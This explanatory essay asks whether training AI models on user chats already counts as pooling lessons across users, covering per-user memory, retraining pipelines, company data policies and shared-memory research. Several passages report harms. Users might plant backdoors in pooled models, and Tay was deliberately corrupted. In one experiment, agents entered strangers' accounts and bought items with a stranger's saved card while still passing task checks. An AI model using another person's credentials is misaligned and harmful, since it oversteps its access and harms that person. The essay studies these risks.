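# Does training new AI models on users' conversations already amount to pooled learning?

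## What is the difference between per-user memory and pooled learning?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Before releasing a model, developers train it on large collections of text and then on more selective material, a stage called fine-tuning. Ordinary use, such as chatting with an assistant, does not change the weights.

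AI assistants learn from their users in more than one way. Many keep notes on each user, a feature their makers call memory. Developers also collect conversations and train later models on them, so what one person types can affect the answers a later model gives to strangers. People who want to restrict self-modifying AI systems have a reason to treat these differently, because a law could allow notes on each user but forbid sharing what is learned across users. Developers already train on many users' conversations, so how much such a law would achieve depends partly on what counts as sharing.

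### Where a correction can end up

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, divides a language model's memory into knowledge in its weights, working memory of the current conversation, and external storage it can consult. What the model learns from a user can be stored in any of the three.

Ana, a programmer, asks an assistant for code that draws a chart using a software library, a package of ready-made functions. The assistant's code calls a function named draw_line. Ana runs it and gets an error, because version 3 of the library renamed that function plot_line and the model learned from older text. She pastes in the error message and explains the change. Ben, who has never met Ana, uses the same assistant and library and will soon ask the same question.

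At first, the correction exists only in the conversation. Each time the assistant answers, the model processes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. Because that includes Ana's message, it writes plot_line. This usually works well. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a model can often infer from a user's error report which part of its code was wrong and propose a fix. Only Ana benefits, and only while her message stays within the window. Some products can retain part of a conversation a little longer. Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that Claude writes summaries for itself during long sessions to preserve some of their content. But if Ana opens a new chat the next morning, an assistant with no other memory will offer her draw_line again.

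A stored memory gets the correction past the end of the chat. The assistant saves a note, something like "uses version 3 of the charting library; draw_line is now plot_line", and when Ana returns with a related question, the system finds the note and places it in the context window beside her new message. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses this arrangement as a formula, which in simplified form reads:

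answer = f(θ, question, notes retrieved from M)

Here θ stands for the weights and M for the memory store. Saving a note changes M but not θ, so the note affects an answer only when the system retrieves it. With per-user memory, each person has a separate store, so Ana's answers depend on θ and M(Ana), while Ben's depend on θ and M(Ben). Ana's correction is only in M(Ana), so it doesn't affect Ben's answer, and he gets draw_line.

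The note can help Ana for as long as she keeps it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that correcting an item in Claude's memory changes what every later conversation draws on, although each project has its own memory space. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to remove a saved item by deleting both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, because deleting the chat alone may leave the memory in place.

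Users no longer have to ask for notes of this kind. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, describes a background process that reviews past chats and keeps a user's memory current, for instance by changing a planned trip to a past one once the date has passed. OpenAI describes this as learning from many conversations, but it is still per-user memory because it personalizes the service for the user whose chats it reviews.

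The correction can also end up in the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, while content from business customers is excluded by default. If Ana has not opted out, OpenAI may use her exchange to train a successor model, a later version produced by periodic retraining. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested one way to train a model on follow-up messages. They compare what the model wrote with what it would have written had it already seen the user's reply, then adjust the weights towards the better-informed version. In Ana's case, this would make the model more likely to write plot_line before anyone complains.

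If the model learns that lesson, Ben and everyone else who asks about the library will benefit. The benefit lasts as long as the developer offers that model, and longer if later versions keep the lesson. Ana has less control over what the model learns than over her saved notes. OpenAI's opt-out only stops training on new conversations, and deleting a note from her memory page doesn't undo changes already made to the model's weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms in language models, says that memory stored inside a model is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory stored outside it.

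Per-user memory can also be used in training. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on in a personal account, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models. The note that helps only Ana today could therefore be used to train the model that Ben uses next year.

Both text notes and model weights can be kept private to one user or shared among many. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's memory into a model's weights and found that this worked well for recent material, but that the model forgot facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. A company could in principle keep a separate set of weights for each customer. The essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* distinguishes updating one user's weights from merging many users' versions back into the main model, and suggests that merging may be the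 harder technical problem. Text can also be shared by putting it in a store that every user's assistant reads. Since where a lesson is stored doesn't determine who receives it, a rule about sharing has to be based on who can read it.

### The per-user memory rule

The per-user memory rule allows a system to remember things about the person it is serving, but forbids a deployed system (one already in use) to carry what it learns from one user over to others. Under the rule, Ana's assistant could remember plot_line for years, but Ben's assistant could not learn it from her.

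This wording is a reconstruction of an idea, not a quotation from a bill. American lawmakers have proposed broader restrictions. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Such bills leave a gap that something like the per-user rule might fill. The phrase "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, appears once in the Sanders–Casar bill, without a definition, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A legislator who wanted to stop AI systems from modifying themselves, without outlawing an assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian, would need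 a way to separate the two, and the boundary between users is an obvious candidate.

Tests before release are informative only if the system people use stays close to the one that was tested. Wilf-Townsend points out that learning during use could add dangerous abilities to a model, or bring back behavior that its developer had removed, after an audit was over. If all users share the changes, one bad lesson reaches all of them, whether it was a mistake or deliberate. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* asks how a developer would keep users from planting backdoors, hidden behaviors that a chosen input sets off, in a model that combines lessons from many people. Allowing only separate memories would confine the damage to the user who caused it, and would keep a feature that OpenAI says it applies to hundreds of millions of people. However, this rule limits how far a change spreads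 and does little to limit how large the change is. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a drug company or university laboratory using a model in a way that slowly adds to the model's abilities, which could happen without any lesson reaching another customer.

### A broad and a narrow sense of pooling

Pooled learning happens when what a system learns from one user changes how it serves others. If we add a shared store S to the earlier formula, Ben's answer depends on θ, his question, M(Ben) and S. In this simple scheme, Ana's correction can reach him through the weights or the shared store. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which routes a rule against pooling should cover.

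In the broad sense, pooled learning is anything learned from user A that changes what user B receives, no matter how long the process takes or how many engineers are involved. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives an early account of this kind of learning, using self-driving cars. In Drexler's account, the cars do not learn individually. They send their driving experience to a central development process, which trains better software and sends it out to the fleet. N cars can gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. Drexler saw this arrangement as an advantage, partly because developers can test the upgraded software before they release it. In his example, one car's experience reaches all the others, but only through a software release, and the later dispute concerns both of these features.

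The narrow sense is stricter because the running system must itself write to something that all users share, with no separate decision to release the result. ShareMem, a system described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can work this way. Each user has an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks in several steps, with its own local memory. A language model extracts reusable procedures from a user's sessions into that memory. Accepted edits to the local memory then go to a further step, which decides what to change in a pool open to every user's agent. Preferences stay out of the pool, so in Ana's case the new function name could be shared, but her taste in variable names would not be.

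In Hu and colleagues' test on delivery, in-store and travel tasks, the collections of experience started empty and grew as agents completed tasks successfully, and later tasks could use the additions. This is pooling in the narrow sense, though in an experiment rather than a commercial service. For their tests on web browsing and coding, they built the collections beforehand from past material and kept them fixed. A company that compiled a shared store from old logs, froze it and then decided to put it into service would be pooling only in the broad sense, even though no weights had changed.

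The table applies both senses to Ana's correction.

| What happens to the correction | Pooled in the broad sense? | Pooled in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in Ana's conversation | No | No |
| The assistant saves it in Ana's own memory | No | No |
| Training puts it into weights that only Ana uses | No | No |
| The running system adds it to a store that serves everyone | Yes, once it affects Ben's answers | Yes |
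| The developer trains a successor model on it and releases that model | Yes, if the lesson survives training | Disputed |

Retraining meets the broad definition whenever Ben gets plot_line because of something Ana typed. On a first reading, it does not meet the narrow one. After Ana corrects the assistant, only a log of the conversation remains. The developer then selects data and trains a new version, producing a checkpoint, a saved state of the weights that staff can test, release or discard. The model that served Ana never changes, and the company eventually replaces it.

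Someone who thinks retraining is pooled learning in every sense that matters can answer that this description of the system is too narrow. The whole service includes the logging, the training runs and the company that operates them, and together these do write to something everyone shares. Ben may see no difference between the two arrangements. The wording of the per-user rule is open to the same objection, because the rule binds the deployed system and leaves the developer free to carry information between users.

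A defender of the narrow sense will reply that the decision to release is what matters, because somebody can reject the new version. That reply is easier to make about a model that changes twice a year than about one that changes every few hours. No AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use when Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, but the coding-assistant company Cursor was already updating its Tab model several times a day. If an engineer approves each update, there is still a separate decision to release it, however brief. If a script releases whichever version passes an automatic test, the last human decision may have been to install the script, and it is unclear whether that satisfies the narrow definition.

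## How do users' conversations get into the next model?

Ana's correction has to pass through several steps before it can change a successor model's weights, and it can drop out at most of them. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) gives the fullest official account of these steps. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published it in May with its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices interviewed OpenAI employees and tested ChatGPT themselves. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so most of what they report about its internal processes comes from the company. They studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023, and did not assess later ones.

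For those two models, OpenAI used users' chats in fine-tuning, alongside conversations that its staff and contractors had written. It did not use the chats in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. More than 99% of the pre-training data was publicly accessible text, and the rest was licensed material. Because these proportions cover only pre-training, they don't show how much of the fine-tuning data came from users or how much the chats shaped the models.

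### From the log to the training set

The first step is logging. When Ana uses ChatGPT, OpenAI collects her messages, the model's answers, any files or images she uploads and any rating she gives. OpenAI needs her messages to answer her. The commissioners treated training on them as a separate use that may help OpenAI but isn't needed to provide the service, and concluded that users must have a choice about it.

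OpenAI then leaves out the conversations of people who have opted out. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, opting out meant contacting the support team. OpenAI added an online form in February 2023 and an account setting that April, but until April 2024 anyone who used the setting also lost their chat history. OpenAI told the commissioners that by October 2023 a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The commissioners doubted that this reflected what people wanted, since many did not know that OpenAI might train on their chats. Opt-outs probably removed little data in that period.

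OpenAI separates the remaining conversations from the accounts they came from. The text of Ana's exchange may still identify her, for instance if the error message she pasted includes a folder with her name on it, so OpenAI also masks personal identifiers in the text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it used another company's filter, which caught certain identifiers but left in opinions and personal characteristics, some of which could reveal a person's health or ethnicity.

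OpenAI has since built its own masking tool and says it used the tool throughout the training of the models that now power ChatGPT. On a public benchmark called PII Masking 300k, the tool found 98–99% of the real pieces of personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of the text. OpenAI ran this test itself, after fine-tuning the tool on a small part of the same benchmark, so the tool may do worse on real chats. Even at the benchmark rate, it would miss 10,000 to 20,000 of every million identifiers. The tool is probably the Privacy Filter that OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes, although the commissioners do not name it.

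Even a filter that works perfectly will leave plot_line in, because a function's name doesn't identify anyone. Unlinking and masking hide who said something but keep whatever might be useful to other people, which is what a developer wants from the data. They therefore protect Ana's privacy far better than they prevent pooling.

They also weaken provenance, the record of which user or conversation a lesson came from, and training weakens it further. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its models contain no index of which data changed which weights, and that it cannot currently remove a single item from a trained model. When it accepts a request to delete someone's personal information, it blocks the person's verified details from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training runs.

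The last step is to select which of the remaining conversations to train on. OpenAI said it used only a small subset of the interactions it had collected when training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Staff and contractors reviewed the candidates and were told to exclude anything that might contain personal information. The commissioners' report does not give the size of the subset or explain how OpenAI chose it.

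Academic work gives some idea of what a developer might look for. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the WildFeedback dataset keeps roughly 3% of it. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the filter selects conversations in which the user expresses dissatisfaction, asks for a correction or requests a revision. Such a filter would keep a conversation like Ana's, which includes an error message and an explanation of the fix. There is much less to learn from a conversation that ends once the user gets a good answer.

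### Turning a conversation into a training signal

The simplest way to train on a log is to have the model imitate the answers in it. This would backfire in Ana's case, because the first answer in her log is the one that calls draw_line. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried plain imitation on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the answers in WildFeedback. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Some of the logged answers came from older and weaker models, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A developer therefore needs a way to tell what was good or bad about an answer.

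One way is for a person to write a better answer. OpenAI's trainers wrote examples of ideal responses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models learned to imitate them. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats with Gemini, Google's assistant, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who read Ana's chat could pair her original question with code that calls plot_line. Her follow-up message would not have to appear in the training data, even though the reviewer learned the new name from it.

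Developers can also train a model on rankings of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers rank several responses to the same prompt from best to worst, and training then makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. Developers usually train a second model to predict the rankings, so that it can score many more answers than people have time to read. In this method, Ana's chat may supply only the question. If the person ranking the answers has never used version 3 of the library, they may put draw_line first, and her correction is lost.

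A thumbs up or thumbs down takes less work to use, because the user does the judging. But a thumbs down on Ana's first answer would show only that something was wrong with it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* to methods that reduce a written reply to a score or a preference, because much of the reply's guidance is lost. Coding assistants can also collect a judgment without asking for one. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, says it may train on the suggestions that users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify. It reports that training on interactions from Microsoft employees led users to accept more suggestions in several programming languages.

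Self-distillation, the method from Kleine Buening and colleagues described earlier, keeps the whole of the user's next message. It scores each token, or small piece of text, in the original answer by how much the reply changes the probability p that the model gives it:

signal for token i = log [ p(token i | conversation and user's reply) ÷ p(token i | conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer before token i. Suppose the model gave "draw" a probability of 0.8 when it first answered Ana, and gives it 0.02 once it can see her error message. The natural logarithm of 0.02 ÷ 0.8 is about −3.7, a strongly negative signal, so training makes "draw" less likely in that position. If the reply makes no difference, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model learns nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then moved on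 to an arithmetic question, and the signals were close to zero throughout. Nobody has to rank or rewrite answers, and the developer doesn't need a separate model to score them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers that a user had replied to. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 and its IFEval score from 83.9 to 85.0. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised the scores to 50.7 and 84.5, but lowered performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. These gains are modest and come from small open models. They show that unlabeled logs can improve a model, but not which methods the large developers use.

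The experiment also bears on the dispute over whether retraining counts as pooling. Users were replying to OpenAI's models, but the models that learned from their replies came from two other families, Qwen and Olmo. Any developer with the log can therefore use a correction to train any model, not just the one that made the mistake.

However, a user's written reply can express personal taste as well as correct a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks for an email in a more formal tone, and the method penalizes words such as "Hey" and "Quick". That is what the user wanted if the model serves only them, but if it serves everyone, their taste starts to affect emails written for strangers.

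Li and colleagues propose a way to limit this with SLIFT, a system that splits each user reply into parts and classifies each part by how it relates to the original request. Suppose Ana had written that the function is now plot_line, that she likes long variable names, and that she would also like a soup recipe. Any correct answer needs the new function name, so SLIFT would train it into the model's default behavior. Her preference for long variable names is an optional refinement. The soup recipe is unrelated to the chart, so SLIFT would not learn from it.

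SLIFT uses a second component to determine, from the request and the draft answer, whether to apply an optional refinement. This component isn't given the user's identity. It learns from the logs which refinements suit which kinds of task, so Ana's preference for long names could still affect the answer Ben gets if he asks for something similar. ShareMem, the shared store described earlier, is stricter because it keeps preferences out of the pool.

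### Whose conversations are eligible

AI companies that train on users' conversations exclude large groups of users by default, mostly those with business accounts. Paying for a subscription is not enough to be excluded. Anthropic's rules, set out in *Is my data used for model training?* and *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), cover its paid Pro and Max plans as well as the free one. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24, 2026 the company would train on data from individual Copilot users, including those on two paid plans. The table compares these rules with those of OpenAI and Google.

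| Product | Consumer chats | Business and developer accounts | How long the company keeps the data | Feedback from someone who has opted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Eligible unless the user opts out | Excluded unless the organization opts in | Up to three years for chats used in training, as OpenAI told the Canadian commissioners | Makes the whole conversation eligible |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Eligible if the training setting is on | Excluded unless the customer sends feedback or otherwise agrees | Five years if the user allows training, 30 days if not | Anthropic may keep the whole conversation for five years and train on it |
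| Gemini (Google) | Eligible while the Keep Activity setting is on | Workspace content excluded unless the customer gives permission | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | Makes the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats eligible |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Eligible unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise plans excluded | No period given in the announcement | No exception to the opt-out announced |

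A message Ana sends at work can therefore be excluded from training even if the same message would be eligible when sent from home. Consumers can also keep a single conversation out. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats, Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, and Google does not train on temporary chats in Gemini.

According to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), before August 2025 Anthropic used consumer chats for training only if users had turned the setting on. It may now use them unless users turn it off. Anthropic describes this as giving people a choice, and existing users had to make one by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. Chats that a user deletes do not go into future training. An exception is conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to train models for its safeguards team. Those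 models help detect misuse, so training them is further from pooling than training the assistant that Ben talks to.

Clicking a rating button can reverse an opt-out. OpenAI still accepts feedback from users who have opted out, and a thumbs up or down applies to the entire conversation, not only to the rated answer. Google includes the last 24 hours of chats, along with any files in them. Anthropic may also train on a commercial customer's chats if the customer sends feedback through the rating buttons. Organizations that use OpenAI's developer platform can turn on a thumbs-down button that lets their staff share the conversation up to that point. Ana is most likely to press such a button when the assistant has just given her code that doesn't work, so the exception selects the conversations that are most useful for training.

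Some of the exclusions are narrower than they sound. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is stored there, but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while someone is working on it, unless the user opts out. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting stops Google from training its models on future chats, unless the user sends feedback. The activity settings don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services.

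Meta's practice is less well documented. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, comparing them mainly with California's consumer privacy law. They found that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that some kept the data indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. Meta and Google also disclosed that they might use information from their other products to train models or personalize the chatbot.

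The finding that all six companies train on conversations by default matches the terms Anthropic introduced in August 2025, but Wheeler's account of the earlier terms suggests that Claude users still had to opt in in May 2025. King and colleagues studied policies, which show what a company allows itself to do. A default makes a conversation eligible for training but doesn't show that it was selected.

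The defaults could also change. Quebec's privacy commission concluded that provincial law requires the training setting to be off by default, and recommended that OpenAI change the setting. OpenAI argued that this requirement doesn't apply to it. The federal commissioner, working under a different law, accepted that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent, partly because more people understand that developers train models on chats. If other governments followed Quebec, the pool would probably shrink a lot, since few people change the default, judging by the Canadian figures from 2023.

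### What the companies do not disclose

The most important missing number is the share of training data that comes from users' conversations, which would give a better idea of how much users contribute to the next model. OpenAI's statement that it used a small subset of chats is about the share of conversations used in training, which indicates how likely Ana's chat is to be used. A small share of conversations can still make up a large share of the training data. If a company collected a billion chats and trained on 1% of them, it would have ten million, which could be most of its fine-tuning data.

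OpenAI has not published either figure for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts noted that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out how the company built its dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety. They also found the company's public explanation of its data sources generic and vague. OpenAI told them that publicly available internet sources still make up the vast majority of the training data for its current models. Chats could still have a large or a small role in fine-tuning, because pre-training uses so much more text.

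Privacy policies do little to fill the gap. King and colleagues found that they often lack essential information, and that readers had to consult at least six documents to learn how OpenAI handles chats. Even complete policies would mostly state what a company may do. Outsiders would still need to know how it selects conversations, which of the conversion methods it applies to them, and which model learned from which months of chats.

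The amount of data also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues changed a model's benchmark scores by training it on 14,000 conversations, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A company could truthfully say it trains on very few of its users' chats even if those chats noticeably change how the next model behaves.

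## How does a memory shared live between users work, and what happens in it?

With a live shared memory, the assistant that serves Ana writes a note about her correction, and the assistant that serves Ben reads it. With retraining, the correction must go through logging, filtering, selection, training and release before it can reach Ben.

### From one user's task to another's answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, break such a system into three operations. A write operation W updates the shared store S after an interaction. A read operation R picks out the entries that seem relevant to the next request, and the model answers with those entries in view. For Ana and Ben, in simplified form:

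new S = W(old S, Ana's conversation)

Ben's answer = f(θ, Ben's question, R(new S, Ben's question))

The weights θ stay the same throughout, as they do when an assistant saves a note for one user. When Ben's assistant retrieves "draw_line is now plot_line", the model handles the note much as it would if Ben had typed it himself, so the correction can help him as soon as it is saved. But the search has to find it. If Ben asks for "a graph" and the search doesn't match that to a note about charts, the assistant gives him the old name, draw_line.

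GitHub (2026) built a system of this kind for Copilot. The store belongs to a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history. In GitHub's example, Copilot is reviewing an experienced developer's proposed change and finds that the same version number has to appear in three files. It uses a storage tool to record this fact, the reason it matters and the lines of code that support it. When a Copilot agent next starts work on that repository, the system adds the most recent records to its prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on a record. If the lines contradict the record, the agent should store a corrected version. If a newcomer then updates only one of the three files, Copilot will warn them based on the record it made while reviewing their colleague's change.

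This is pooled learning in the narrow sense, in a commercial product, though only among people who work on the same code. GitHub tested the memory by giving it to some users' agents and not to others. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. Feedback on Copilot's code review comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. Because GitHub compared memory with no memory, these figures don't show how much of the difference came from colleagues' records rather than the user's own.

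### Who shares a store today

According to GitHub, Copilot stores facts about a repository, which are available to everyone who has access to Copilot Memory there, and a person's preferences, which apply only to that person. Only people with permission to change the code can cause Copilot to create a fact. When Copilot asks for permission to save something, it now shows whether the entry will be private or visible to all contributors, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion scope and the Copilot CLI* (2026). The feature has been on by default for individual paid plans since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). On business plans, an administrator has to enable it.

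Companies that build their own agents on Claude can get something similar from Anthropic. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can share with different levels of access, including stores for a whole organization. One customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, uses agents that learn from every session within the limits of a workspace, and Anthropic reports that this cut their first-pass errors by 97%. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents with memory that a whole team can use and correct in conversation. If such an agent keeps one accountant's correction and applies it for her colleague, it is also pooling in the narrow sense.

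Each of these stores is limited to one repository, workspace or organization, so none of the products shares lessons among all its customers. The group sharing a store could be two friends with a private project or the staff of a large company. A popular public repository might have a much larger group, since anyone can read the code, but the shared facts would still concern only that code.

Even so, a per-user memory rule taken literally would forbid team tools, because a colleague is another user. A legislator who wanted to keep these tools legal would have to exempt groups, and then decide how large a group could be before sharing within it became what the rule was meant to stop.

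Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of what happens when a system learns from the public. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat their words on request, which explains some of the worst posts without any learning. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, but did not publish a technical account of how it learned, or of whether one person's messages changed its replies to others. Tay is therefore poor evidence about shared memory, though it is good evidence that some members of the public will try to corrupt a chatbot.

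### What users gain from each other's experience

Researchers have since tested shared memory directly, mostly with simulated users. Hu and colleagues built ShareMem, a system that keeps preferences out of the shared pool. Using four models, they compared it with an otherwise matched system in which each agent could read only its own user's experience. Depending on the model, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps in web navigation by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. Success on delivery, in-store and travel tasks rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and coding scores rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

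The gain from sharing depended heavily on what a user's own agent had already learned. In the main web test, the researchers gave all the training examples for a website to one simulated user and the test tasks for that site to another, the arrangement most favorable to sharing. When they redistributed the examples for one of the models so that users had experience of the right website for about half of their tasks, its gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. The gain disappeared when users had that experience for nearly all of their tasks. Similarly, Ana's note helps Ben because he has never used version 3 of the library, but it would be of little use to someone who works with that version every day.

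The quality of the shared material also mattered. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrations in the web experiments with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, the advantage from sharing shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 0.3. The proportion of correct steps fell from 46.6% to 40.7% with sharing, and from 41.9% to 40.4% without it. A live store in a real service would fill up mostly with agents' own attempts, so the smaller advantage may be more realistic unless the service filters them.

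In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. Their system, MIXUA, decides separately for each lesson who may read it. The options are one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everyone. For example, a user's preference about document format stays with that user, while a lesson about a bug in a public library goes to everyone. The researchers paired five synthetic users with seven agents and ran three rounds of 171 attempts at coding, spreadsheet and similar tasks. They repeated tasks across pairs on a fixed schedule to tell whose experience had helped.

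The table shows results for three ways of organizing the memory. Gains are the percentage-point increase in the share of tasks passed in the second and third rounds, compared with no memory.

| Who can read the lessons | Gain on all tasks | Gain on tasks that only other users with other agents had tried | Stated preferences still followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user and agent that produced them | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
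| Everyone, through one common store | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% |
| MIXUA decides for each lesson, with a review after every round | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

Part of this gain came from repeated tasks, since a lesson in the store could be the fix for one particular task. In a separate test with randomly assigned tasks, MIXUA still gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had attempted before, compared with 5.5 for the common store.

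They also froze the stores after the third round and tested them on 20 new tasks. A frozen MIXUA store raised the pass rate by 9.4 points. This result matters for the dispute over what counts as pooling because it suggests a company could collect lessons from many users, freeze and test the collection, and release it with much of the benefit intact.

### When a harmless note misleads someone else

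A lesson that is correct for one user can be wrong for another. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a hospital employee asks an agent how many patients were seen last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores that interpretation. A later user who means the previous calendar year asks the same question and gets 2 instead of 0, with no sign that anything has changed.

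The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They tested it with two agents, one that queries medical databases and one that works in a simulated Slack workspace. They wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly on its own. They then ran every task with and without the convention in the shared store. The convention changed the outcome in 60% and 71% of runs on the two medical databases and in 57% of runs in Slack.

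Those rates don't measure how often contamination would happen in an office, because the researchers deliberately chose conventions that would cause errors and later tasks that were likely to trigger them. The experiment does show that an agent often fails to notice when a stored convention doesn't apply, though it used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may notice more often. The errors were also hard to spot. On one of the medical databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

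In a test closer to ordinary use, Hu and colleagues let agents in one version of their system see other users' preferences, each labeled with its owner's identity, and instructed them not to substitute these for the current user's. Among the failed tasks in which an agent had seen someone else's preferences, they counted a failure as misuse only if a model judged three times out of three that the agent had adopted another person's preference and that this had broken a requirement of the task. Misuse accounted for 3.5% of these failures in the delivery, in-store and travel tasks and 3.4% in coding, where the rate for one model, Gemma, was 10.7%. On average, agents that could see other people's preferences also completed fewer tasks than agents that shared only procedures.

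The gap between 3% and 60% arises largely because the two teams counted different things. Yang and colleagues created collisions and measured how many caused errors, while Hu and colleagues looked for collisions among failures that occurred naturally. Hu's figure is a better guide to a system with labels and separate preferences, and Yang's is a warning about a store that mixes everything together.

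### Private facts and other people's accounts

A shared store can also reveal things its users never meant to share. Wang and colleagues tested for this by planting invented private facts in the agents' working folders, for example in a half-completed loan application with a dull file name. Agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in 11% to 26% of attempts. MIXUA divides the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part and gives each to a separate writer. The writer that sees the protected part can save only to the owner's memory.

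This worked well for the planted facts. The researchers searched the stores about 18,000 times for each of four versions of the system. Three versions had put no private fact where another user could read it. The fourth had four violations, which disappeared once the system reviewed its store after each round. Preferences leaked more often, turning up in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of searches. A leaked preference for a date format is mostly a nuisance, but the system was meant to keep preferences with their owners too.

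Passwords are a more serious case. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports what agents do when they come across another user's login. The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 past logins into one shared store. When five notes were retrieved for each task, they included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required.

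The agents hardly ever used other people's logins. DeepSeek Flash entered another person's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Counting how often private information reaches an agent would therefore greatly overstate how often the agent misuses it.

The researchers then made the situation harder. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's working login and presented it as the user's own record. Seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and made changes in it in 4 to 15. Standard tests of task success missed some of this. In one run, the agent bought the right earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed all nine checks. When the researchers left the user's own login beside the wrong one, use of the wrong account fell from 31 of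 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek Flash and to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

Changing how the note was worded made nearly as much difference, as this table of runs (out of 35) shows.

| How the memory presents the other person's login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A record with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| The same record, with an instruction to use only the current user's logins | 13 | 25 |
| A record with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 |
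| A record with the owner's name at the start | 4 | 3 |
| A sentence about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 |
| The same sentence, naming the owner | 0 | 1 |
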